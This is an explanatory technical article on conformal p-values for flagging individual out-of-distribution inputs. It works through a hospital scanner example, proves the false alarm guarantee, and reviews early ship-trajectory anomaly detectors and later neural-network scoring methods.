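# Conformal p-values for flagging individual out-of-distribution inputs

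## Conformal p-values for a single input

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike the data its builders worked with. Conformal p-values are a statistical method for doing this one input at a time. The method ranks a new input among a set of ordinary examples by how unusual each one looks, then converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. A low p-value is evidence that the input came from a different source. The method's main advantage is that it limits the false alarm rate. A user who flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or lower will flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average. This holds for any model and any kind of data, as long as the ordinary inputs and the examples come from the same source.

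### An unfamiliar scanner

Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier to help read tissue slides. The classifier was trained on images from one scanner, and then images from a different scanner start to arrive. The patients and diseases have not changed, but the images' colour and sharpness may differ enough to affect the classifier's predictions.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, isolated this effect for prostate biopsies. They trained a system on images from one scanner and tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that machine and another, so that only the scanner differed. The system returned a set of possible diagnoses for each slide, and the researchers set a limit in advance on how often the set could miss the true diagnosis. The error rate stayed within the limit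 on the original scanner but exceeded it on the other at every setting they tried. A statistical test comparing whole batches needed 49 slides to detect the difference between scanners.

The hospital also can't count on the classifier's confidence to drop when the images change. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, built white-blood-cell classifiers on top of 15 pretrained networks and tested them on four public image collections, each with its own equipment. On the home collection, the classifiers scored 0.98 to 0.997 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1 that weights every cell type equally. On the other collections, their scores fell by 34–72%. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 0.004 to 0.35, mostly because they were confident in wrong answers. So the hospital wants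 a separate alarm, ideally one that can go off at the first strange slide.

An inlier is an image from the same distribution as the hospital's own reference images, where "distribution" covers everything that shapes an image, from patients and staining to scanner and file format. An out-of-distribution input, or outlier, comes from any other distribution. These definitions depend on an image's origin and not its appearance, so a bizarre image from the familiar scanner is still an inlier, and any image from the new scanner is an outlier even if it looks ordinary.

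A score is a number that measures how unusual an image looks. Higher usually means more unusual, though some papers reverse the direction. One common score is the distance between an image's features and those of the training images, where features are the numbers a neural network classifier computes from an image on the way to its answer. This score might catch images from a new scanner. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, plotted the features of several pathology models and found that, in all but one, images grouped by scanner rather than by specimen.

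A raw score has no natural scale. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give the example of a score of 17.5, which can't be interpreted without knowing how often ordinary data produce something as extreme. If the hospital knew the full distribution of scores among inliers, it could look up the share of inliers that score at least as high as the new image. But it has only a sample of inliers, and the conformal p-value uses that sample with an exact guarantee.

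### From score to p-value

The hospital first splits its clean images into a training set and a calibration set of n images. It uses the training set to build the score, then applies the finished score to each calibration image.

For each new image, the hospital tests the null hypothesis, or default assumption, that the image is an inlier. A p-value is a number that is rarely small when the null hypothesis is true. For every t between 0 and 1, the probability that an inlier's p-value is at most t is itself at most t. The hospital picks a cutoff α, such as 0.05, and flags the image if its p-value is at most α. The false alarm rate is the probability of flagging an inlier, and power is the share of out-of-distribution images that the test flags.

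The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the test score) / (n + 1).

Lei (2021), in *Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with Conformal P-values*, credits it to work by Vovk and colleagues from 2003 and 2005. Suppose the hospital has nine calibration images, with scores 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.62. The results for four possible new images are as follows.

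| Test score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 10/10 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 6/10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2/10 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1/10 |

Scores of 0.90 and 900 both get a p-value of 0.10, because only the rank matters. This is the smallest p-value possible with nine calibration images, since the minimum with n images is 1/(n + 1). With a cutoff of 0.10, the hospital flags every image that scores above 0.62, but with a cutoff of 0.05 it can never flag anything. Very small calibration sets are therefore impractical when the cutoff is low.

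### Why the false alarm rate holds

The guarantee holds when the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence is not necessary. For example, images drawn at random without replacement from a finite archive are dependent, since each draw changes what remains, but they are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely.

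Take an inlier as the new image, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

1. Put the test score together with the n calibration scores. With nine calibration images this makes ten numbers.
2. Forget which of them belongs to the new image. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the test score.
3. Let R be the rank of the test score counted from the top, so that the highest score has R = 1. By step 2, R takes each value from 1 to n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).
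4. The number of calibration scores above the test score is R − 1, so p = R/(n + 1).
5. The p-value is therefore at most α exactly when R is at most (n + 1)α. The number of ranks that satisfy this is (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number, so the probability is that whole number divided by n + 1, which is never more than α.

In the example, α = 0.25 gives (n + 1)α = 2.5, so two ranks qualify and the false alarm rate is 0.20. The argument holds for any calibration set size, any score distribution, and any kind of model that computes the score. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive the same result as a special case of the permutation test, a classical method that compares the data in their actual order with every possible reordering. When the test statistic is the rank of the last point, this comparison reduces to a single count.

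The "+1" in the formula counts the test score itself. It makes little difference when n is large, but the proof fails without it. If the hospital used the plain fraction of calibration scores at least as high as the test score, an image scoring above all nine would get p = 0. An inlier should never get p = 0, but one in ten would, so a hospital using a cutoff of 0.01 would have a false alarm rate of 10%.

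Ties push the p-value up. The image that scored 0.30 in the table has four calibration scores strictly above it and one equal to it, so its rank could be 5 or 6. Choosing between them at random would restore the uniform ranks of step 3. The formula always uses the larger rank, so the p-value is never lower, and the false alarm rate never higher, than with a random choice. Statisticians call such a test conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate falls short of α by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the test score ties with some calibration score, so the shortfall is small when ties are rare. It can be large when the score takes only a few distinct values. If every image gets the same score, every p-value is 1 and the hospital never flags anything.

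### Keeping the calibration images out of the score

Step 2 fails if the hospital builds the score from the calibration images. Suppose the score is the distance from an image to the nearest image in a reference library, and the library includes the nine calibration images. Each calibration image then scores zero, because its nearest match is itself. Any new image, even an inlier, has a positive score, which is higher than all nine, so it gets p = 1/10. At a cutoff of 0.10, the hospital would flag every inlier. Real models overfit less severely, but their p-values are still too small because the calibration images score lower than comparable new images.

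A clean split avoids the problem because the score is a fixed function once training is over, and applying a fixed function to exchangeable images gives exchangeable scores. (Full conformal p-values, the older form of the method, need no split because the score is refitted with the test input included.) The calibration images must play no part in any choice that shapes the score, including informal choices. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) used conformal p-values to screen chest X-rays, with a set of 3,000 calibration images. For one auxiliary model, they left out 86 of these images because they had already used them to develop that model.

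Exchangeability can also fail for reasons unrelated to the score. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point to data collected over time, where neighbouring observations resemble each other and their order carries information. In a hospital, the more common problem is probably having several images of the same patient, which are more alike than images of different patients. Shahriyar and colleagues kept one X-ray per patient.

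### What the guarantee averages over

The probability in the proof is over the draw of both the calibration set and the new image. This guarantee is called marginal validity, and it does not limit the false-positive rate for a particular calibration set. With nine calibration images and a cutoff of 0.10, the hospital flags any image that scores above its highest calibration score. All nine calibration images may happen to fall among the 75% of inliers that look least unusual. For independent draws, the chance of this is 0.75 to the ninth power, or about 7.5%, and the hospital would then flag more than a quarter of all inliers for as long as it kept that calibration set. Other hospitals with luckier draws would flag almost none, and the average over all hospitals would be 10%. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) raise much the same objection in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*,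 noting that marginal validity holds across many researchers with different data sets, which may not satisfy a researcher who has only one.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of inliers. For example, the overall false alarm rate can be 5% when the detector flags half the images from one ward that supplies a tenth of the total, and none from anywhere else.

The first of these worries shrinks with a large calibration set, and the observed false alarm rate can come very close to the theoretical one. Shahriyar and colleagues wanted to catch AI-generated X-rays, so their score measured how synthetic an image looked. They used 3,000 calibration images from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a cutoff of 0.05, for which Step 5 gives a false alarm rate of 150/3,001, just under 5%. They flagged 110 of 2,297 further images from the same collection, or 4.8%. They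 also flagged 4,677 of 5,000 synthetic images from a generator they had not used to build the score.

Then they tested 957 genuine X-rays from a different source, Indiana University's Open-I collection, and flagged 568 of them, or 59%. These were false alarms for their purpose, since the images were real, but correct detections under the null hypothesis being tested, since the images did not come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. Users can easily miss this distinction because they tend to have a more specific null hypothesis in mind, such as "this image is genuine" or "this image is safe to classify". A low p-value cannot distinguish a forgery from a genuine image taken on a different machine.

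### Reading a p-value

The chance that an image with a p-value of 0.05 is out-of-distribution depends on how common outliers are, which the p-value formula leaves out. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean a 95% chance that the image is out-of-distribution. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2017), the American Statistical Association's guidance, warns against this reading for p-values in general. Suppose 1,000 images arrive, 10 of them from an unfamiliar scanner, and the hospital's test has 90% power at a cutoff of 0.05. It will flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 50 of the 990 inliers, so only 15% of the flagged images are outliers. If half of the 1,000 images came from the unfamiliar scanner, about 95% of the flagged images would be outliers. False flags accumulate and become a central problem once the hospital screens many inputs.

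The p-value is also not the probability that the classifier gets the image wrong. A new scanner may shift the colours slightly without making any diagnosis wrong, while an inlier may be a borderline case that both the classifier and the pathologist get wrong. A hospital that mainly cares about wrong diagnoses therefore needs a second tool to predict them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise many popular scores for measuring the classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign, which they argue is different from whether the input came from another distribution. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect out-of-distribution inputs did poorly at predicting a model's errors.

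And a high p-value does not certify an inlier. It may only mean that the score is bad.

### Valid p-values from a useless score

Suppose the hospital replaces its score with a random number generator. The proof still holds, so the hospital flags at most 5% of inliers at a cutoff of 0.05. It also flags at most 5% of the images from the unfamiliar scanner. The p-values are still valid because validity comes from the ranking, but the test is worthless because its power to detect outliers comes from the score.

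Scores almost this bad also occur unintentionally. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell apart airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. They scored each picture by the distance between its features and those of the training classes. They evaluated the score by AUROC, the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC for dogs was 0.537. With a large calibration set, the average p-value of an outlier is roughly one minus the AUROC, so dogs would average about 0.46, compared with 0.50 for inliers. The network was never trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily, which no amount of calibration data would fix.

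Power also depends on the kind of outlier. In the chest X-ray study, one score at one cutoff caught 94% of the synthetic images and 59% of those from Indiana. The calibration set contains only inliers, so it could not have been used to predict either figure. Lei notes that the rate of missed outliers can be controlled when labelled outliers are available. For the hospital, this means collecting slides from other scanners and counting how many the test flags, though the next unfamiliar scanner may be unlike any of them.

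## The first conformal anomaly detectors, 1999–2015

Conformal p-values began as a tool for classification. In the late 1990s, Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London, wanted to attach a reliable level of confidence to each prediction. To classify a handwritten digit, they tried each label from 0 to 9, added the digit with that label to the training examples, and ranked how strange it looked among them. The rank gave a p-value for each label, and they could rule out any label with a low one. The same method flags outliers when "normal" is the only possible label, since an input for which that label is ruled out is an outlier. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

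### Scoring old and new inputs together

The early version was the full, or transductive, p-value, in which every example helps to define the score and also takes part in the ranking. With n old examples, the steps are:

1. Add the new example, making n + 1.
2. Score each of the n + 1 examples by how much it differs from the other n.
3. Count the scores at least as high as the new example's, including its own, and divide by n + 1.

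The ranking is fair because step 2 treats every example alike. Suppose four ships have crossed a shipping lane 1, 2, 4 and 7 km from a buoy, and each ship's score is the distance to the nearest other crossing. A fifth ship crosses at 12 km. The five scores are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the new ship has the highest score and p = 1/5. If it had crossed at 8 km, the scores would have been 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and p would have been 1. The ship at 7 km scores 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, because the new ship has become its nearest neighbour. Each new example can therefore change the old scores, and recomputing them makes the full p-value slow to compute.

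### Why the alarms are independent

Marginal validity concerns a single new example. For a stream, Vovk and colleagues proved something stronger, provided that each new example joins the comparison set after its test. They used a smoothed p-value, which breaks ties at random:

p = (number of higher scores + τ × number of equal scores) / (n + 1).

Here τ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new example's own score counts as one of the equal scores. For the ship at 8 km, one score is higher and four are equal, so p = (1 + 4τ)/5.

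If the stream is exchangeable, the smoothed p-values are independent of one another, and each is uniform between 0 and 1. The proof works backwards:

1. Take the first 100 examples without their order. Each is equally likely to have come last, so the 100th p-value is uniform.
2. Reveal which one came last. This fixes the 100th p-value, apart from the random tie-break, but gives no information about the order of the other 99.
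3. Each of those 99 is equally likely to have come 99th, so the 99th p-value is uniform whatever the 100th was.
4. Continue in the same way back to the first example.

Similarly, in a run of independent random numbers, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of being the highest so far, whether or not the tenth was.

Because false alarms are independent, their number is predictable. With a threshold of 0.01 and 10,000 inliers, the expected number is 100, and the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of such streams. As the stream gets longer, the false alarm rate approaches 1%.

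### A detector for ships

Maritime surveillance was an early application. According to the thesis *Anomaly detection in trajectory data for surveillance applications*, only a few analysts monitor the 3,000–4,000 commercial vessels typically in the Baltic Sea, and they need to notice unexpected stops or departures from normal routes. A detector with a predictable alarm rate would let them match the number of alarms to the time they have.

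Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, at the University of Skövde in Sweden, brought conformal prediction to this problem. They started with *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (2010). In *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, from 2012, they set out their general method, the Conformal Anomaly Detector (CAD), and traced it to a paper of the year before. For each new trajectory, CAD works as follows:

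1. Pool the new trajectory with the earlier ones.
2. Score every trajectory against the rest of the pool.
3. Draw τ and compute the smoothed p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the threshold.

The user chooses only the threshold and the score. Laxhammar and Falkman (2011) used a nearest-neighbour score in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*. Their later version sums a trajectory's distances to the k most similar trajectories. The directed Hausdorff distance from trajectory A to trajectory B is the largest distance from any point of A to its closest point of B. The two trajectories can have different numbers of points.

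This distance also suits ships that are still under way. As a ship's track gains points, its largest gap never shrinks, so its score never falls and its p-value never rises. An analyst can therefore recompute the p-value throughout the voyage and act on the first alarm. Any ship that triggers an alarm midway would also trigger one at the end, so the repeated checks do not raise the false alarm rate.

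The online theorem requires the comparison set to contain only inliers, which is hard to ensure for ship traffic because nobody labels every voyage. If the operators add every trajectory, undetected outliers with high scores enter the comparison set and make later outliers look less unusual. If they add only trajectories that raised no alarm, they discard the most unusual inliers, and the false alarm rate rises. Laxhammar and Falkman proposed a compromise in which an analyst checks only the alarms and the system adds everything except confirmed outliers, although this still lets in outliers that raise no alarm.

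### What the trajectory experiments measured

In the 2011 study, Laxhammar and Falkman reported high sensitivity and a low false alarm rate on two public data sets, without tuning any parameters. *Online Learning and Sequential Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (2014) was a larger comparison on four labelled data sets. They described their detector's performance as competitive with the baseline, the discords algorithm, which looks for the sequence farthest from its nearest match.

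Guo and Bardera (2018) reran the 2014 detector in *SHNN-CAD+* and gave more detail. One test used 100 synthetic streams of 2,000 trajectories, where each trajectory had a 1% chance of being an outlier. The measure was F1, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It equals twice the number of outliers caught, divided by the number of alarms plus the number of outliers. They quote the original F1 results for three thresholds. If the overall alarm rate matched the threshold, these results imply roughly the following averages per stream.

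| Threshold | F1 | Alarms | Outliers caught, of 20 | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 53.5% | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 74.6% | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 61.7% | 40 | 18.5 | 54% |

The detector did best when the threshold equalled the true share of outliers, which an operator would not normally know. At a threshold of 0.02, it caught nearly every outlier, but more than half of its alarms were false.

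Guo and Bardera also criticised the score because the Hausdorff distance ignores direction, so a car driving the wrong way along a lane looks normal. They compared only points at similar stages of the two journeys, which captures direction and takes less time. With this and two other changes, processing 2,000 trajectories took 40 seconds, compared with 128 seconds for a basic implementation of the original.

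Another weakness is that a score for the whole trajectory can hide a short deviation. In the 2012 paper, Laxhammar and Falkman addressed this with a sliding window, which compares each stretch of a fixed length with the closest-matching stretch of every other trajectory. Each stretch is scored by its local outlier factor, and the trajectory's score is the highest value over all its stretches. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a high value means the point is unusually isolated for its area. This local comparison is useful because a ship 200 metres off course in a narrow harbour channel may be behaving strangely, while ships in open water are routinely farther apart than that. The paper reports no experimental results. Laxhammar and Falkman thought computing the score exactly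 would be difficult or impossible, so they suggested checking a grid of positions.

### A cheaper version

Laxhammar and Falkman reduced the computation needed with the Inductive Conformal Anomaly Detector (ICAD), which they tested in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (2015). ICAD uses the split p-value from the previous section, except that each new score joins the calibration set after its test. The training set stays fixed, so earlier scores never change and each new example needs only one new score. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (Ishimtsev, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for the amount of computation in both versions. For 1,000 initial examples and a stream of 10,000, CAD computes about 60 million scores and ICAD about 10,000. The online theorem still applies, because ICAD is a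 special case of CAD in which each example is scored only against the training set.

In the 2015 study, Laxhammar and Falkman ran ICAD with a local-outlier score on unlabelled vessel trajectories and found that the alarm rate matched the threshold. If every trajectory joins the comparison set and the whole stream is exchangeable, outliers included, the theorem fixes the combined rate of true and false alarms, so even random scores would have produced this match. The result supports the assumption that the stream was close to exchangeable, but it can't show whether the flagged ships deserved attention.

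### The 2016 Numenta competition

The company Numenta ran a contest to test whether the alarms were useful. The benchmark had 58 labelled time series, including server loads, machine sensors and road traffic. A detector gained points for catching an anomaly early and lost points for false alarms and misses. A detector that raised no alarms scored 0, and a perfect one scored 100.

Burnaev and Ishimtsev (2016), in *Conformalized density- and distance-based anomaly detection in time-series data*, described the prototype that took third place. They represented each point in a series as a vector of the most recent values, measured its distance to the nearest vectors in a training window, and ranked the result among calibration scores. Their nearest-neighbour detector scored 58.0, compared with 65.3 for Numenta's own detector and 47.1 for Twitter's. Adding the conformal step to the local outlier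 factor raised its score from 6.4 to 36.7. A likely reason is that each detector had to use the same settings on all 58 series, and ranks put very different series on one scale.

The contest did not test the false alarm guarantee, because the benchmark chose each detector's threshold to maximise its score. The guarantee would also have been doubtful, because the prototype's formula left out the "+1" and the data were far from exchangeable. Ishimtsev and colleagues used vectors of 19 consecutive values in their follow-up, so each vector shared 18 values with the next. They noted this overlap and called for research on its effects.

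False alarms were a serious problem. On the Numenta data, the follow-up detector at first scored −34.0, worse than raising no alarms. The researchers added a rule that suppressed further alarms for a while after each strong one, which raised the score to 56.8. With the same rule, a version that replaced the conformal step with a simple rescaling of the raw score reached 54.9, so the rule improved this detector far more than the conformal step did. But in a simpler detector that used one value and one neighbour at a time, the conformal step alone raised the score from −291.0 to 53.8.

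### Choosing a score without labelled outliers

All these comparisons relied on labelled outliers, which are scarce in many applications. In *The efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection*, a doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, Smith (2016) asked how to choose a score without them. Validity can't guide the choice, since it holds for every score. Scores differ in efficiency, which here means how low the p-values of outliers are.

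Smith first reviewed the existing measures. AUROC needs labelled outliers and averages over all false alarm rates, including rates that no operator would accept. In one of Smith's illustrations, a detector with an AUROC of 0.675 catches fewer outliers at low false alarm rates than one with 0.665. Most efficiency measures from conformal classification give better scores to p-values that are high for one label and low for the others, so they are poorly suited to anomaly detection, where the only label is "normal".

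Smith proposed two criteria for comparing scores without labelled outliers, the average p-value and a logarithmic variant, and applied them to ship trajectories. The average has to include points other than inliers, because inlier p-values average about 0.5 under any score. One option is to spread artificial points across all possible inputs and prefer the score that gives them the lowest p-values. This favours scores with a tight boundary around the inliers, but it may select a poor score if real outliers cluster in one small region.

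### Fixed calibration sets and false alarms

The online theorem assumes a comparison set that keeps growing, but many users want to calibrate once and then leave the detector unchanged. As a compromise, Ishimtsev and colleagues considered a window of the m most recent scores and gave a weaker guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration scores, the false alarm rate is at most the threshold plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.039, so a threshold of 0.01 guarantees only that the false alarm rate is below about 5%.

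With one fixed calibration set, the p-values are also not independent, because every new input is compared with the same calibration scores. The early work on these detectors did not examine how this dependence affects tests of many inputs at once, and it offered no way to limit the share of alarms that are false. Laxhammar and Falkman could measure that share afterwards on labelled data, but an operator at sea had no rule for choosing a threshold that would keep it below, say, 10%.

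## Conformal p-values from neural-network scores, from 2020

Laxhammar and Falkman could compare ship tracks point by point, but comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly because two pictures of the same cat may differ at almost every pixel. In 2020, researchers began taking their scores from deep neural networks, leaving the ranking step almost unchanged. Feiyang Cai and Xenofon Koutsoukos did this for time series that year, pooling evidence from several consecutive inputs. Work on single images soon followed, most of it on the choice of score.

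### What the main scores measure

**Softmax confidence** uses the last step of a classifier, the softmax function, which converts the network's outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. The score is minus the largest of these numbers, so it is high when no class has a large number. It needs no extra training, but it fails when the network assigns a large number to one class for an image that belongs to none of them.

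**Distance in feature space** has several versions. The simplest is the distance to the nearest training image. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, define roughly as

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

h is the image's feature vector, μ is the average feature vector for the class the network predicts, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary within a class. A gap of 2 units between h and μ adds far more to the distance in a direction where inliers vary by 0.1 than in one where they vary by 10. Distance scores can flag out-of-distribution images that the classifier labels with confidence, but they miss differences that the network never learned to represent, such as the one between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

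The **reconstruction error** score is the squared difference between an image and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The developers train the autoencoder only on inliers, so it should rebuild unfamiliar images poorly, although it may rebuild some simple ones well.

### Autoencoders

In 2021, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues applied reconstruction error to single images in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*. Their encoder outputs a predicted class as well as a code, and the decoder uses both to rebuild the image. The code is partly random, so each rebuilt version differs a little. For a new image, the detector makes ten versions, averages their errors and ranks the average among the calibration scores.

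They tested three kinds of change and measured the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Inliers | Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-and-white handwritten digits | The same digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.998 |
| MNIST | SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 1.000 |
| Six MNIST digits | The other four digits | 0.943 |
| Six SVHN digits | The other four digits | 0.840 |
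| Six classes of CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | The other four classes | 0.692 |
| Gearbox vibrations under low load | The same faults under high load | 0.682 |

The detector was almost perfect when the image's whole style changed but weak when only the subject changed. An AUROC of 0.692 means that outliers have an average p-value of about 0.31. Cai and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the pixels that most affected the predicted class, but this slightly lowered the AUROC on all three tests with unknown classes.

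They report no false alarm rates at fixed thresholds, and the usual guarantee does not cover their procedure. Each calibration score uses one rebuilt version of the input, while each test score is an average over ten, so an inlier's test score is not exchangeable with the calibration scores. Averaging reduces noise in the test score, which probably makes false alarms rarer at low thresholds. Their p-value formula also omits the "+1", which makes false alarms more common.

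Their alternative to averaging has a more serious problem. This method computes a p-value for each of the ten versions and combines them into a statistic that grows when many are small. If the ten p-values were independent, at most 1 inlier in 37 would have a statistic above 37. But all ten come from the same image, so an inlier that is slightly hard to rebuild gets ten low p-values. In the extreme case where the ten are always equal, a p-value of 0.1 gives a statistic of about 37, and one inlier in ten would reach it.

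### Predictable responses to transformed images

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) used a different property of neural networks. A network can learn to respond predictably when an image is rotated or stretched, for example by estimating the angle of rotation. It learns this from inliers, so the skill may not carry over to unfamiliar images, and the size of the network's error can serve as a score.

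For the main experiments, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 to compare an original image with a transformed copy and estimate the transformation. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw five random transformations, each combining a change of scale, a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and small shifts of the four corners.
2. Apply each one to the image and let the network estimate its parameters.
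3. Add up the five squared errors to get the score.
4. Rank this score among the calibration scores, each of which uses five fresh transformations of its own.

Step 4 treats calibration and test images alike, so inlier scores are exchangeable and the p-value is valid despite the randomness. Using several transformations raises power because an unfamiliar image may behave normally under one of them but is less likely to do so under all five.

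The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at a 10% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers.

| Outliers | Softmax confidence | 1 transformation | 5 transformations | 20 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 55.7 | 84.1 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 66.1 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 50.5 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
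| Places365 (scenes) | 52.8 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The gains over softmax confidence are large for SVHN and Places365 but negligible for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those of CIFAR-10 in style and size. The softmax baseline may also be weaker than usual, because Kaur and colleagues built its classifier on top of the frozen transformation network instead of training an ordinary one from scratch.

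Power also depended on which data set supplied the inliers. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers and five transformations, the method caught 94% of SVHN images, but when Kaur and colleagues trained on SVHN instead, it caught only 41% of CIFAR-10 images at the same false alarm rate. The p-values carried little information on sound recordings, where the average AUROC was 0.60 with 20 transformations, compared with 0.55 for softmax confidence.

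To check the false alarm rate, the researchers drew five calibration sets of 1,000 images from a pool of 5,000 and tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. The average rate stayed at or below the threshold, as the theory predicts. (They abbreviate "false detection rate" to FDR, but they mean the false alarm rate, not the false discovery rate.)

Kaur and colleagues also tried a score that compares the network's class probabilities for the original and the transformed image using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It performed relatively poorly. An inlier scores low because the network recognises the object in both images, but an outlier may also score low because the network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes both times.

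### Several p-values for one input

Each score misses some kinds of outlier, so it is natural to use several, but adding them up can hide the evidence that an input is an outlier. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution for inliers. If, for some kind of outlier, the first score's mean rises by 1 and the second's falls by 1, the sum has the same distribution as it does for inliers. A test based on the sum therefore flags these outliers no more often than it flags inliers.

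Magesh and colleagues instead compute a separate conformal p-value for each score. The simplest way to combine K of them is to flag the input if any p-value is at most α/K. An inlier has at most an α/K chance of failing each test, so its chance of failing at least one is at most α. This rule ignores cases where many scores are moderately high and none is extreme. To use that evidence, they adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a rule that people more often apply across many inputs:

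1. Sort the K p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the i-th lowest with αi/(K × C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
3. Flag the input if any of the K comparisons succeeds.

With 11 scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, the rule flags an input if its lowest p-value is at most 0.0015, or its two lowest are at most 0.0030, and so on, up to all 11 being at most 0.0166. The sum of fractions in C allows for any dependence between the scores, which matters because they all come from the same image. The factor 1 + ε is a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set.

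The guarantee applies to one fixed calibration set. If the set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ over its draw, the rule flags an inlier with probability at most α. The guarantee does not bound the share of flagged inputs that are inliers or the rule's power to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

The condition on calibration set size can be demanding. For 11 scores, α = 0.10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.10, it requires roughly 10,600 images. With the 5,000 used in the experiments, ε would have to be about 2, which lowers every cutoff by a third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the measured false alarm rates stayed below the limit in every setting. They were close to the limit for one pairing of network and data set and well below it for another.

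The experiments combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers with Gram scores and the energy score. Gram scores measure whether the correlations between features in a layer fall outside the range seen in training. The energy score summarises the overall size of the classifier's outputs. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at a 10% false alarm rate by a DenseNet, a standard image network, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers.

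| Outliers | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy | All nine scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0 | 90.0 | 42.4 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 82.8 | 80.0 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| LSUN | 84.1 | 81.8 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 83.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 96.3 |

The energy score is the best individual score for three of these data sets and by far the worst for SVHN. An operator who chose it after testing on scenes would miss most SVHN images. The combination beats each individual score here, and its results vary much less. But with CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the combination of Mahalanobis and Gram scores caught 70.8% of SVHN images on DenseNet, while the ordinary Gram score caught 77.9%. Adding a score lowers the cutoffs for the others, so a score that contributes nothing reduces power.

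### Error margins for benchmarks

Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC, or by the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Both figures depend on a finite sample of inliers. Novello and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat this sample as a calibration set and report a cautious estimate. Their main concern is safety certification, where overestimating the error rate is more acceptable than underestimating it.

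One experiment used 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 SVHN images each. With a p-value cutoff of 0.10, the actual false alarm rate varied from set to set, as theory predicts. For sets of this size, the rate should fall between about 9.4% and 10.6% for 95% of sets.

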